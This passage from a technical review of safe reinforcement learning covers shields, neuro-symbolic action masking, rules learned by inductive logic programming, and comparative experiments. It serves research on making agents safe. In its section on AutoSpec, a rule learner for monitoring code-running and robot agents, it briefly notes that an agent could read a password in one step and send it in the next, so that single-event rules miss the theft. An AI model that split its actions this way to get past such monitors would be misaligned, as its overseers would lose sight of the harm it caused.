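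where β is the probability that the option ends at s′ and P̂ is the critic's current estimate for the remaining steps. If the current step is safe with probability 0.9, the option is certain to continue and P̂ is 0.5, the target is 0.45. The shield then reweights options in the same way that PLPG reweights actions.

Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N steps, there is only one correct set of safety values, and exact calculation reaches it in at most N rounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent behaves safely, because a neural critic only approximates these values and unsafe options can still have some probability of being chosen.

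The experiments used LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. The agent had to reach a goal without entering cells with pedestrians, who blocked the shortest route during school time. The larger map also had a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the agent repeated its previous move with probability 0.3 instead of making the one it chose. If the agent is moving towards a pedestrian one cell away and decides to stop, it still has a 30 per cent chance of hitting them. Stopping one cell earlier reduces the risk to 9 per cent, but a one-step shield does not require this.

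The percentages below show how many fewer violations the new method had than each baseline. The critic was trained either alongside the policy or beforehand.

| Map and baseline | Critic learns alongside | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, options without a shield | 87% | Near-zero violations |
| Larger, options with a Lagrangian penalty | 83% | Near-zero violations |
| Smaller, options with a fixed reward penalty | 79% | 99% |
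| Smaller, options with a Lagrangian penalty | 80% | 99% |
| Smaller, one-step probabilistic shield | 75% | 98% |

The comparison with unshielded options is the most informative, because both agents choose among the same behaviours and only one has a shield. On the larger map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. The agent with a fixed penalty also never learned to reach it, at any of the six penalty sizes. The Lagrangian agent reached the goal but had 773 violations in the tuning runs. A faster-moving multiplier cut this to about 210, but the agent no longer reached the goal.

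The near-zero results may understate violations, because a policy without a working shield would commit some while collecting data to pretrain the critic. If the counts exclude these, the version that trains the critic alongside the policy is the fairer comparison.

### Where to put the rules

Ascari and colleagues apply their shield throughout training. In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) compare three places to apply the same preconditions, which are rules for when an action is permitted. For example, a robot may close its gripper only if its fingers are open, it isn't holding anything and it has reached the block.

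- The verifier applies the rules only after training. It blocks forbidden actions, and if exactly one of the actions covered by the rules is permitted, it carries that action out.
- The enforcer does much the same during training too, so the policy only has to learn how to move.
- The learner trains part of the network to imitate the rules, with no outside check afterwards.

In a maze with a locked door and a hidden key, PPO with an exploration bonus succeeded in 88.8 per cent of episodes. The verifier raised this to 90.0 per cent, the learner to 93.8 and the enforcer to 98.2. Only the enforcer's gain is clearly larger than the spread between runs, which was 6 to 8 percentage points for the other agents. On a simulated arm that picks up a block, every version reached a success rate of about 97 per cent, but the enforcer and the learner reached that rate in roughly 100,000 steps instead of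 250,000.

The third test was a taxi-routing task on a real street map of 741 junctions. On trips with unfamiliar endpoints, the verifier succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time, the enforcer 68.4 and the learner 64.0, although the learner had six times as much training. This weakens Oswald and colleagues' conclusion that applying the rules while the agent learns is most effective.

The experiments measured task success, not violations. The verifier and enforcer guarantee that no covered action breaks its precondition, provided that the rules are valid and the facts are correct. The learner has no such guarantee, because its copy of the rules is approximate. The verifier and enforcer also carry out permitted actions by themselves, so if a sensor wrongly reports that the gripper has reached the block, the enforcer starts a bad grasp.

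### Learning the facts from violations

In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) have the agent learn during training to identify facts from what it observes. In their version of Sudoku, the agent sees an image of handwritten digits and writes one digit per step. People supply the preconditions, such as "write 1 here only if there is no 1 in this row or column", and general constraints, such as "no cell contains two digits". The network receives no labels for the digits in the image.

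The method, NSAM, works in four steps:

1. A program compiles the constraints into a circuit that gives zero probability to any impossible board.
2. A neural network reads the image and sets the circuit's remaining probabilities.
3. The circuit returns the most likely board, and NSAM blocks every action whose precondition is false on that board.
4. After each move, the agent receives a yes-or-no label for whether a violation occurred, and periodic updates train the network to predict these labels.

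One label can teach the agent about several actions, because the rules connect them. In a test with a single forbidden move, NSAM lowered the probability of four related actions, while PPO-Lagrangian lowered only the probability of the forbidden move.

Han and colleagues compared NSAM with six other methods on 16 puzzle tasks, with five seeds. The table shows the share of training episodes with at least one illegal move, which counts as a violation here.

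| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PLPG | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Ten queens on a chessboard | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Picture Sudoku, 2 × 2 | 25.0% | 16.1% | 6.1% |
| Picture Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

NSAM had the lowest violation rate on all 16 tasks, between 0.1 and 6.1 per cent. Replacing the circuit with an ordinary network made training highly unstable, so the built-in constraints evidently help. Most violations came early, before the network had learned to read the board. A physical robot would have to make real mistakes to get the same labels.

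NSAM also discards uncertainty before it acts, because it uses only the most likely board. The circuit ensures that this board is possible, but it may not match the image. If the network assigns a digit probability 0.55 of being 1 and 0.45 of being 2, the most likely board has a 1 there. NSAM then permits a 2 in the same row, with a 45 per cent chance of a violation.

### When the network misreads the facts

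Even with correct rules, all these methods fail if the facts are wrong. Suppose there is a ghost on the left in the earlier example, but the network gives it a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.8. The shield then raises the probability of going left from 60 to 61 per cent, because going left now looks safer than the average action.

Yang and colleagues used pre-trained sensor networks with an accuracy above 99 per cent on 100 validation images. At 99 per cent accuracy, four sensors with independent errors would produce at least one wrong reading in about 4 per cent of steps, or about eight steps in a 200-step episode. ProbLog also treats the sensor facts as independent, but glare on a camera could corrupt several at once.

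We learn less about such errors from the other experiments. Han and colleagues measured violations, which include the effects of misreading, but not the accuracy of individual symbols. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. Oswald and colleagues did not test perception errors either, and their guarantee assumes there are none.

### Can the rules train the perception?

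Defenders of these methods reply that gradients can pass through a differentiable rule into the sensor network, so the agent can learn to perceive better as well as act better. Yang and colleagues point out that PLPG allows this, but they kept their sensor networks fixed during reinforcement learning and so didn't test it.

On its own, PLPG's safety term would be a poor training signal for perception, because the network could reduce the loss by predicting that there are no ghosts. In the three-action example, changing the reading on the left from 0.8 to 0 cuts the loss from 0.26 to 0.02, while the real danger increases. Training perception requires labels from outside the policy, such as NSAM's records of actual violations.

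In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on images from a real robot. An object detector finds the objects, and a small network estimates the probability of facts such as "the robot is holding scissors" and "the scissors are close to a person". A hand-written rule multiplies these estimates, so 0.9 and 0.8 give a 0.72 probability of danger. Comparing this result with the scene's label provides a gradient for both estimates.

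Ye and colleagues' system judged 92 to 100 per cent of scenes correctly on each of seven tasks, and 92 per cent when one model handled all seven. Ordinary image classifiers, each trained for a single task, scored between 79 and 98 per cent. This is good evidence that rules can help train perception, though the test of individual facts used only five images per fact. The experiments used still images and trained no policy. If the detector misses an object, the rules receive no information about it.

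A network can reach a correct verdict from incorrect facts. In the scissors example, a network that confused "holding scissors" with "close to a person" would still get the same product, and the mistake would appear only when another rule used one of the facts separately. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) calls a related problem "symbol hallucination". In its image-classification experiments, networks trained through a program often reached the right answer with symbols that people did not see in the image. Ye and colleagues found that their learned facts stayed accurate with new objects and in new tasks, which makes such confusion less likely in their case.

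Another approach allows for errors in perception. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the single most likely state with a set of plausible states, and permits only actions that a shield allows in all of them. For the uncertain Sudoku digit, the set would probably include both 1 and 2, so the agent could write neither in that row. The sets come from conformal prediction, which lets the designer choose how often a set may miss the true state, for example 5 per cent of the time. A smaller error rate requires larger sets, which leave the agent fewer permitted actions.

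## Experiments with safety rules learned from examples

The logic shields and action masks above rely on rules that people wrote by hand. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is meant for cases where nobody has written the rule but people can recognise safe and unsafe situations. They label examples, and a program searches for a short logical rule that fits the labels. A person can read the rule and a shield can enforce it, but it may be wrong in situations that the examples don't cover.

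### The learning task

An ILP task has three parts:

- The background knowledge B contains what is already known, such as which cells lie next to each other.
- The permitted rules S_M are all the rules that the program may learn. The user defines them by listing the allowed predicates and the maximum length. A predicate is a property or relation, such as lava(C) for "cell C contains lava".
- The examples E describe situations and the correct answer in each.

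The program looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules from S_M that gives the correct answer for every example when combined with B. If several sets qualify, it returns the shortest.

Most of the experiments below use a system called ILASP, which Law, Russo and Broda (2020) describe in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*. ILASP learns rules in answer set programming, a language for stating logical problems. A typical rule is

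sample(R) :- guess(R, V), V > 60

which means that the agent can sample rock R if it believes with more than 60 per cent probability that the rock is valuable. A solver combines the rules with known facts and returns answer sets, which are minimal sets of facts that satisfy every rule. If the agent gives rock 1 a probability of 50 per cent and rock 2 a probability of 70 per cent, the only answer set contains those two facts and sample(2). The language also has hard constraints, which rule out answer sets, and weak constraints, which rank them. With weak constraints, ILASP can learn preferences as well as prohibitions.

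### A lava rule from four examples

Suppose a robot can see the cell ahead and the cell to its right, and can tell whether the floor is wet. A person labels four situations:

| Situation | Lava | Floor | Moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ahead | Wet | Unsafe |
| 2 | Ahead | Dry | Unsafe |
| 3 | To the right | Dry | Safe |
| 4 | None | Dry | Safe |

Every permitted rule concludes "forbidden", meaning that the robot must not move forward. A rule can have up to two of the conditions ahead(C), lava(C) and wet. This gives seven rules, including one with no conditions, and 2⁷ = 128 possible hypotheses. The short ones all fail:

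- An empty hypothesis permits the unsafe moves in situations 1 and 2.
- A rule that always forbids moving forward blocks the safe moves in 3 and 4. The condition ahead(C) alone has the same effect, because there is always a cell ahead.
- "forbidden :- wet" permits the unsafe move in 2.
- "forbidden :- lava(C)" blocks the safe move in 3, where the lava is to the right.

The shortest hypothesis that fits all four situations is

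forbidden :- ahead(C), lava(C)

or "do not move forward if the cell ahead is lava".

Without situation 2, the rule "forbidden :- wet" fits the remaining three situations and is shorter than the correct rule, so ILP returns it. The robot will then drive into lava whenever the floor is dry. Removing situation 3 instead produces "forbidden :- lava(C)", which stops the robot whenever it sees lava anywhere. Removing situation 1 or 4 does not change the learned rule.

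The example that prevents the dangerous mistake is also the hardest to collect. The robot has to drive into lava on a dry floor to record situation 2, unless a person who already knows about lava supplies it.

Law and colleagues give a similar example with three coins. From two throws of all three, ILASP learned that every coin lands on either heads or tails, even though the first coin landed on heads both times. If the examples include only one throw, the shortest program lists the three results as permanent facts.

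### Noisy labels and large searches

People sometimes mislabel examples, so ILASP can also accept a hypothesis that gets some of them wrong. The user gives each example a penalty, and ILASP minimises

length of H + total penalty of the examples that H gets wrong

In the lava task, the correct rule has length 3 (one conclusion and two conditions) and makes no mistakes, so its score is 3. If each penalty is 1, the empty hypothesis scores 0 + 2 = 2. ILASP chooses it because its score is lower, which means treating both unsafe examples as noise and permitting everything. If each penalty is 2, the empty hypothesis scores 4 and ILASP chooses the correct rule. Rare accidents therefore need large penalties, but these also give wrongly recorded accidents more influence.

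The search can also become very large. Law and colleagues describe several versions of ILASP that address different parts of this problem. ILASP2i starts with no examples. It repeatedly finds the shortest program that fits the examples chosen so far and adds an example that the program gets wrong, until the program fits them all. On tasks with hundreds of examples, it can be more than 100 times faster than its predecessor. ILASP3 handles noise better. But all these versions begin by listing every permitted rule, so none of them scales well to a large S_M. A newer system, FastLAS, generates only a subset of these rules that is certain to contain an optimal solution, although its first version could not learn recursive rules.

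### Rules that guide a planner

In *Learning Logic Specifications for Soft Policy Guidance in POMCP*, Mazzi, Meli and colleagues (2023) used ILASP to learn from the decisions of POMCP, a planner for tasks where the agent can't observe the full state. Before each action, POMCP simulates many possible futures from states that fit what the agent has observed, then picks the action with the best simulated return.

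Mazzi and colleagues' main test was rocksample, in which an agent moves around a grid with rocks at known positions. The agent earns 10 points for sampling a valuable rock or leaving on the right-hand side, and loses 10 for sampling a worthless rock. It can check a rock from a distance with an imperfect sensor. They ran POMCP 1,000 times on a 12 × 12 grid with four rocks, using 32,768 simulations per decision, and kept the runs with at least average returns, which provided about 8,500 examples. ILASP searched about 29,500 permitted rules and took around seven minutes on the slowest part.

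One of the learned rules is that the agent should sample its target rock if it is on the rock, hasn't sampled it yet and is at least 90 per cent sure that the rock is valuable. The planner, POMCP, uses such rules as advice. It treats a recommended action as if that action had already done well in ten simulations, but it can still choose a different one after enough real simulations.

The rules raised the return by up to 15 to 20 per cent on the training grid and nearly doubled it on a 24 × 24 grid. But both versions of the planner used a hand-written heuristic in their simulations, so the experiment tested the learned rules as an addition to expert knowledge.

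Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024) removed that heuristic in *Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* and let the learned rules guide the simulations too. On the training grid, POMCP performed as well with the rules and 1,024 simulations as it did with 32,768 simulations and no rules. This cut the time per decision from about 1 second to 0.1 seconds.

They also ran experiments on pocman, a version of Pac-Man in which the agent has to infer where the ghosts and food are, and tested two other planners, DESPOT and AdaOPS. The table shows average returns.

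| Task and planner | No heuristic | Learned rules | Hand-written heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample, 20 × 20, 20 rocks, POMCP | 9.83 | 13.99 | 16.32 |
| Rocksample, 20 × 20, 20 rocks, AdaOPS | 0.03 | 10.81 | Not tested |
| Pocman, 10 × 10, two ghosts, DESPOT | 2.67 | 53.42 | 51.52 |
| Pocman, 17 × 19, four ghosts, DESPOT | −8.63 | 64.91 | 71.31 |

The learned rules recover much of the benefit of expert advice, and they transfer to larger maps than those in the training data. The largest gains overstate the rules' benefit, however, because they are measured against DESPOT and AdaOPS without a heuristic, which assume the same default action in every state. When AdaOPS had a better estimate of the highest possible return, the rules no longer helped on the 20 × 20 grid. In pocman, the rules made no significant difference to POMCP.

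### Guidance is not a safety proof

These rules improve performance but don't prove that the agent is safe, and neither study was designed to show that. Meli and colleagues explain that learning a hard constraint would require negative examples, usually from an expert, of what must never happen. Their examples show only what the planner did in its better runs.

The learned rules would be poor safety rules. In pocman, ILASP learned a rule to move in any direction without a wall where the probability of a ghost within six cells is at most 50 per cent. Such a move can be sensible for an agent that has to collect food quickly, but a safety rule should not accept an even chance of a ghost nearby.

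Mazzi and colleagues also tested a task in which an agent must reach a goal before its battery runs out. Under one learned rule, the agent should move on if the next charging station is at most four steps away. In their set-up it always is, so the rule applies even when the battery is nearly empty. Together, the rules still raised the return by up to 20 per cent on long paths, because the planner weighed them against its own simulations.

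Being able to ignore the learned rules protects the planner from bad ones. When Mazzi and colleagues learned rules from below-average or poorly planned runs, returns fell by less than 14 per cent on the smaller grids and rose by about 50 per cent on the largest. A safety rule can't be optional in this way, because the planner could then ignore it even when it was correct.

### Explaining a trained agent

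ILP can also summarise what a reinforcement learning agent has learned. The workshop paper *Towards neurosymbolic RL via inductive learning of answer set programs* does this for an agent trained on Pac-Man for 50,000 episodes. It takes the five best episodes from every 100 and learns three rules, which recommend moving in a direction if:

- there is food within four cells, no wall in the way and no ghost closer than four cells;
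- there is food in the next cell; or
- there is a power capsule within four cells.

Only the first rule mentions ghosts. Under the second, the agent should take a piece of food even if a ghost is right behind it. Anyone can spot this problem by reading the rule, but it would be much harder to spot in a table of network weights. The three rules cover only 84 per cent of the examples, though, so we can't tell whether the agent ignores the ghost or is cautious in the cases the rules don't cover.

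A second agent then used the rules to explore, choosing its random moves only from those the rules recommended. Over five seeds, it earned a much higher reward than the first agent, but training took 19 per cent longer on average. The comparison favours the second agent because its rules came from an agent that had already finished training. The experiment didn't count violations.

These rules also have no memory of earlier steps. Meli and colleagues note that ILASP could not learn one part of the expert's advice for rocksample, to check a rock only if the agent had checked it fewer than five times. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025) extends the approach to sequences of repeated moves in the same two domains.

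### AutoSpec

AutoSpec (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, June 2026) learns rules that are explicitly about safety, for language-model agents that run code or control household robots. It starts with an expert's rules and revises them whenever they conflict with people's labels.

The labels apply to traces, which are records of everything an agent did in one session. A rule is a combination of predicates such as "deletes files" or "is near a danger zone", and a trace counts as unsafe if any rule matches any event in it. AutoSpec repeats four steps:

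1. It runs the current rules on all the labelled traces and collects the mistakes. These are unsafe traces that the rules missed and safe traces that they flagged.
2. ILASP finds the simplest combination of predicates that is true of the missed traces and false of the false alarms.
3. AutoSpec uses those predicates to generate possible edits. It can add a condition or an exception to a rule, remove a condition, or add a new rule.
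4. It scores every edited rule set on the labelled traces and keeps the best if it beats the current one. Otherwise it stops.

AutoSpec uses the same kind of counterexample loop that Zhu and colleagues used to synthesise programs. Their solver looked for counterexamples among all possible starting states, so a finished loop was a proof, whereas AutoSpec looks only at the traces that people have labelled.

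In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the first rule flags every network call. Nine harmless scripts that install software packages trigger it, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals passwords through a channel the rule doesn't monitor, so AutoSpec adds a second rule for events that read credentials and contact an outside host.

The second rule shows a limitation of matching single events. An agent could read a password in one step and send it in the next, and neither event alone would match the rule. Ma and colleagues point out that a predicate can check the agent's history, but someone has to write that predicate first.

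### AutoSpec's results and test sets

The code data contain 91 unsafe traces from an existing benchmark and 100 safe ones that a language model generated. The robot data contain 100 traces from simulated households, of which 52 are unsafe. Ma and colleagues measure success with the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of unsafe traces that the rules catch, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of unsafe traces they miss.

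| Method | Code: F1 | Code: missed / false alarms | Robots: F1 | Robots: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.698 | 1 / 31 | 0.493 | 35 / 0 |
| Language-model classifier | 0.813 | 12 / 0 | 0.881 | 4 / 9 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 0.480 | 26 / 0 | 0.667 | 26 / 0 |
| AutoSpec | 0.980 | 0 / 2 | 0.933 | 3 / 4 |

The expert rules for code caught almost all unsafe cases but raised many false alarms, while the rules for robots missed two-thirds of the unsafe traces. AutoSpec corrected both problems in four or five rounds, and each run took about 20 seconds or less.

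Ma and colleagues state that these scores come from traces that AutoSpec had not used for learning, but this seems inconsistent with their numbers. In the robot test, AutoSpec missed three unsafe traces and caught 94.2 per cent, which implies a total of 52. The whole data set contains only 52 unsafe traces, so none would have been left to learn from. AutoSpec's scores of 0.980 and 0.933 are also identical to those that the paper reports for its training data. In the code test, AutoSpec's results imply 48 unsafe traces and the other methods' results imply 38, so the methods don't seem to have been tested on the same traces.

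A separate experiment gives a better idea of how AutoSpec performs on new tasks. Ma and colleagues learned rules from 70 per cent of the traces and tested them on the other 30 per cent. F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot score is still far above the expert rules' 0.493, so the improvement is probably real. But the learned rules missed about 8 per cent of the unsafe code traces and 11 per cent of the unsafe robot traces, and the robot test had only about 30 traces.

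The code test may also be easier than real use. Ma and colleagues asked the language model for safe operations that resemble the unsafe ones but don't trigger security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from predicates of this kind, so these instructions could make the safe and unsafe operations easier to separate.

ILP seems to matter for the result. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a simple ranking of predicates, F1 on the code training data fell from 0.98 to 0.20. They argue that a decision tree would be less suitable because it can't make small, traceable edits to existing rules, but they didn't test one. With only 16 to 24 predicates per domain, a decision tree would have been an easy and useful comparison.

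F1 is a questionable target for safety because it treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose a rule set catches all 48 unsafe traces and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.83. An edit that removes ten false alarms but misses one unsafe trace raises F1 to 0.90, so AutoSpec would rank the edited rules higher. Few engineers would accept that edit if the missed trace deleted a company's files.

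### Learning the model or the predicates instead

ILP learns the rule and takes the predicates as given. Ye and colleagues did the reverse with their robot images: a person wrote the danger rule, and a network learned to recognise facts such as "holding scissors". The two approaches could complement each other, but their errors would also combine. If the predicate for lava is wrong in some of the examples, ILP may learn a rule that compensates for the mistake and fails once somebody fixes the predicate.

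A third option is to learn the environment model that a shield needs, which researchers have done since 2022 using automata learning. The algorithm arranges the agent's recorded runs in a tree, with one branch for each sequence of actions and observations. It then merges points where the recorded futures look statistically alike. This produces a small MDP with estimated transition probabilities, from which an engineer can build a probabilistic shield. The agent then collects more data with the shield on, and the algorithm learns a better model.

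A shield based on a learned model can't account for a transition that never appeared in the data. On the icy grid from the section on shields, the robot slides towards the lava with probability 0.1, so it has a 12 per cent chance of making 20 moves on ice without sliding. In that case, the learned model would contain no slides, and the shield would let the robot cross right next to the lava. The model is also least accurate at the start of training, so the shield gives the weakest protection when the agent needs it most.

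### The case for ILP

Leech, Schoots and Skalse compare ILP with neural networks in *Safety Properties of Inductive Logic Programming* (2020). They find that ILP has several safety advantages, and the lava rule illustrates most of them.

- A person can read it. In a small study that Leech and colleagues cite, 16 people could apply a concept after seeing an ILP program for it, even though they hadn't been able to work it out themselves.
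- A person can edit it. If the robot must also avoid acid, an engineer can add one rule without retraining anything.
- A program can often verify it. To check whether a learned program M satisfies a specification s, one adds "not s" to M and tests whether this leads to a contradiction. In the worst case this is as hard as it is for neural networks, but in practice it is often easy.
- Renaming predicates or repeating examples doesn't change what it means.

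The AutoSpec study supports the first two points. Ten practitioners rated its rules 4.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 4.83 for ease of modification, compared with 3.45 and 2.73 for the explanations of a language-model classifier. These ratings are opinions, and Ma and colleagues didn't check whether the practitioners' edits made the rules safer. People can also trust a rule too much because it is easy to read.

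ILP can also learn from fairly little data. The rocksample rules came from fewer than 500 selected runs, while Meli and colleagues cite a neural method that needed more than 100,000 iterations. However, how much less data ILP needs depends on how much the user has already decided.

To see why, suppose the examples are a random sample of the situations the agent will face. A hypothesis that is wrong in more than 1 per cent of situations fits all n examples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ. The lava task has 128 hypotheses, so the probability that any of the bad ones fits all the examples is at most 128 × 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls below 5 per cent at 781 examples. If the hypothesis is a single rule chosen from 29,500, the same calculation gives about 1,320 examples. If it can combine any number of those rules, the calculation gives about two million.

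ILP therefore needs few examples mainly because the user has excluded most hypotheses in advance. Leech and colleagues warn that heavily customising the set of permitted rules comes close to writing the solution by hand. A customised set may also exclude the correct rule. For instance, without the predicate ahead(C), ILP could not learn the lava rule from any number of examples.

### The limits of learned rules

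The calculation above gives a high-probability guarantee, but none of the experiments meets its conditions. The planning studies selected the best runs, and AutoSpec's traces come from benchmarks and a language model. An agent that follows a new rule also visits different situations from those in its training data. When ILP allows no errors, it does guarantee that the rule fits the examples.

Changing one label can also change the rule completely. If somebody mislabels situation 2 in the lava task as safe, the shortest hypothesis becomes "forbidden :- wet". Leech and colleagues point out that ILP is robust to changes in how people write the examples, but not to changes in what they mean.

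The most basic limitation of ILP is that it needs predicates, so it works where somebody has already described the world in symbols, as in a board game or a log of tool calls. Leech and colleagues doubt that rules can capture most human concepts and think a complete logical description of human values is unlikely. Combining ILP with neural networks would extend its range, but they find that existing combinations tend to lose the properties that made ILP attractive.

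The experiments suggest using inductive logic programming (ILP) to write specifications for other systems. People would label examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, ILP would propose a rule, and people would check and correct it before another system used it. This seems more realistic than having ILP control the agent directly, because a person could notice that "do not move forward on a wet floor" is a strange rule for avoiding lava. Once the rule passes that check, a shield can enforce it exactly, with a proof that covers every policy. The proof remains valid even if the rule is wrong, so a robot following the wet-floor rule could drive into lava on a dry floor without violating its specification.

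## Tests of the families on the same tasks

Most of the results so far come from separate experiments with different tasks, budgets and definitions of a violation, so they can't show which method is better. Fewer studies compare methods directly. Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with CPO, and Ascari and colleagues compared option shields with Lagrangian training. Three other papers compare several methods on identical tasks. One covers ways of correcting an unsafe action, and two compare shields with constrained optimisation.

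### Replacement, projection and masking

Once a program can tell which actions are safe, it can use this knowledge in several ways. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hanna Krasowski, Jakob Thumm and colleagues distinguish three:

- Replacement exchanges an unsafe action for a safe one, which is either random or the output of a failsafe controller.
- Projection exchanges an unsafe action for the nearest safe one.
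- Masking lets the policy choose only from the safe actions.

Suppose the pendulum's motor accepts actions from −30 to 30, only those up to 10 are safe at the moment, and the policy outputs 20. Random replacement changes the output to any number from −30 to 10, and projection changes it to 10. Masking is simple for a short list of actions, because the program can set the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescale the rest. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to devise their own version, which shrinks the full range of outputs onto a safe range. The two ranges must have the same centre, so here the safe range can only be −10 to 10. An output of 20 becomes 6.7, and an output of 5, which was already safe, becomes 1.7.

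The three types cut across the families. REVEL and post-shields replace actions, barrier filters project them, and pre-shields mask them.

### The quadrotor test

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on the pendulum and on a simulated four-rotor drone (a quadrotor) that moves only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor task has six state variables, two actions and small random disturbances. For each task they computed one invariant set and used it for every method, so differences in reward come from how each method corrects actions, not from better safety knowledge.

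The set has flat faces, described by inequalities Cs ≤ q, so the check that every possible next state lies inside it is

Cc + |CG|1 ≤ q

where c is the predicted next state, G describes how far disturbances can shift it, and 1 is a vector of ones. If one face is θ + 0.5ω ≤ 20, the prediction gives 19 and disturbances can add up to 0.8, the action passes this face at 19.8.

They combined each method with five learning algorithms and ten seeds. None of the protected agents had a violation. On the pendulum, nearly all of them earned about the same reward, so most of the useful evidence comes from the quadrotor. The table shows average quadrotor rewards after training with four of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

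| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

With SAC, the fifth algorithm, replacement also beat projection, scoring −0.15 against −0.20. Replacement is therefore best on average, but projection did better with continuous PPO and masking with TD3. Some of these gaps are small compared with the spread of results. For discrete PPO, for example, all three methods had standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.16.

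Without protection, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent and rewards no higher than −0.86, so protection improved both their safety and their performance. Unprotected discrete PPO was an exception, with no violations in the final test and a reward of −0.11, slightly higher than with any of the three methods in the table.

### Why replacement did well

Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection tends to leave the agent with hardly any choice after a few unsafe proposals in a row. It picks the nearest safe action, which lies on the border of the safe range, and this often makes the safe range smaller at the next step. On the border, small rounding errors can also leave the optimisation problem without a solution. Replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one usually avoids the border and adds exploration. Continuous masking can exclude many safe actions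 because it uses a centred range.

These advantages may not carry over to other problems. Picking a random safe action may require computing the whole safe range, and in a complex situation there may be time only for a failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues also cite Ceusters and colleagues, who found that a failsafe controller outperformed random replacement in managing an energy system. On a physical drone, sudden random commands could wear out the motors, and the reward in this test doesn't measure that wear. An engineer who already has a working barrier function may find projection the easiest choice.

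The comparison is reasonably fair because all three methods used the same safe set, and the researchers' own version, continuous masking, did not perform best overall. But a problem with six state variables is still small, and finding the flat faces takes too much computation for larger systems. The unprotected agents were trained without regard to safety, so the test doesn't show how replacement compares with CPO or a Lagrangian method.

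### Which action the agent learns from

The same experiments test the choice of which action to credit after a correction. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the robot carried out. For discrete PPO with random replacement on the quadrotor, this worked badly:

| Learning signal | Reward | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | −0.13 | 2% |
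| Credit the executed action | −0.42 | 82% |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty | −0.11 | 0% |

PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but the replacement actions do not. TD3 can learn from other policies' data, and crediting the executed action made almost no difference to its results (−0.18 against −0.19). Averaged over the five algorithms, the penalty worked best for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks a penalty could need careful tuning or lead the agent to exploit the reward in unintended ways.

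### A shield with a risk budget

The threshold shields described earlier limit the risk of each action but not of a whole run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this by adding to the state a budget q, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from that point on.

When the agent chooses its action probabilities π(a), it also chooses a budget α(s′) for each possible next state. The choice must satisfy

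Σₐ π(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q  and  α(s′) ≥ β(s′)

where β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from s′, computed from a known model as for the threshold shields. The first condition stops the agent from allocating more risk than it has. The second stops it from entering a state with a budget that it can't keep.

The budget stops the robot on the icy grid from stepping from A3 to B3 and back indefinitely. Suppose it starts at A3 with a total budget of 0.02. When it returns from B3, it slides to B2 with probability 0.1, and B2 needs a budget of at least 0.1. The budget left at A3 is therefore at most

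(0.02 − 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.011

After a second trip, about 0.0012 remains. B3 requires 0.01, so the probability that the robot makes a third trip can be at most about 12 per cent.

The budget also deals with the two-room problem of Heck and colleagues, where a shield can't determine what the policy would have done in the other room. The agent has to assign a budget to each room before entering either one. With a total budget of 0.5, it can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but not 1 to both.

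Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy in the enlarged problem, even an untrained one, keeps the total probability of a violation within the initial budget. If β is exact, the best of these policies is also the best safe policy for the original problem. But the agent has more to learn, because it must choose budgets as well as actions.

### The shield against CPO and PPO-Lagrangian

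The tests compared shielded PPO with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. The tasks included a data buffer for media streaming, grids with bombs or lava, and a version of Pacman. Most had between 81 and 900 states. Pacman had more than 100,000, even though the shield's model left out the coins. The permitted probability of a violation ranged from 0.001 to 0.05.

The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on every task. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned good rewards on all the tasks.

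Methods that estimate cost from samples have difficulty with limits this small. In the lava-bridge tasks, the limit was 0.01, an episode could last 600 steps, and the reported settings collected 2,048 steps per update, or about three full-length episodes. One fall in three episodes gives an average cost of 0.33, which is 33 times the limit, while no falls gives zero. The samples are therefore a very poor indication of whether the policy's average cost is near 0.01.

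Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with a limit of 0.5 and larger batches of data for the two rivals:

- On the smaller bomb grid and the media task, CPO reached the best policy at roughly the permitted cost, but much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either task.
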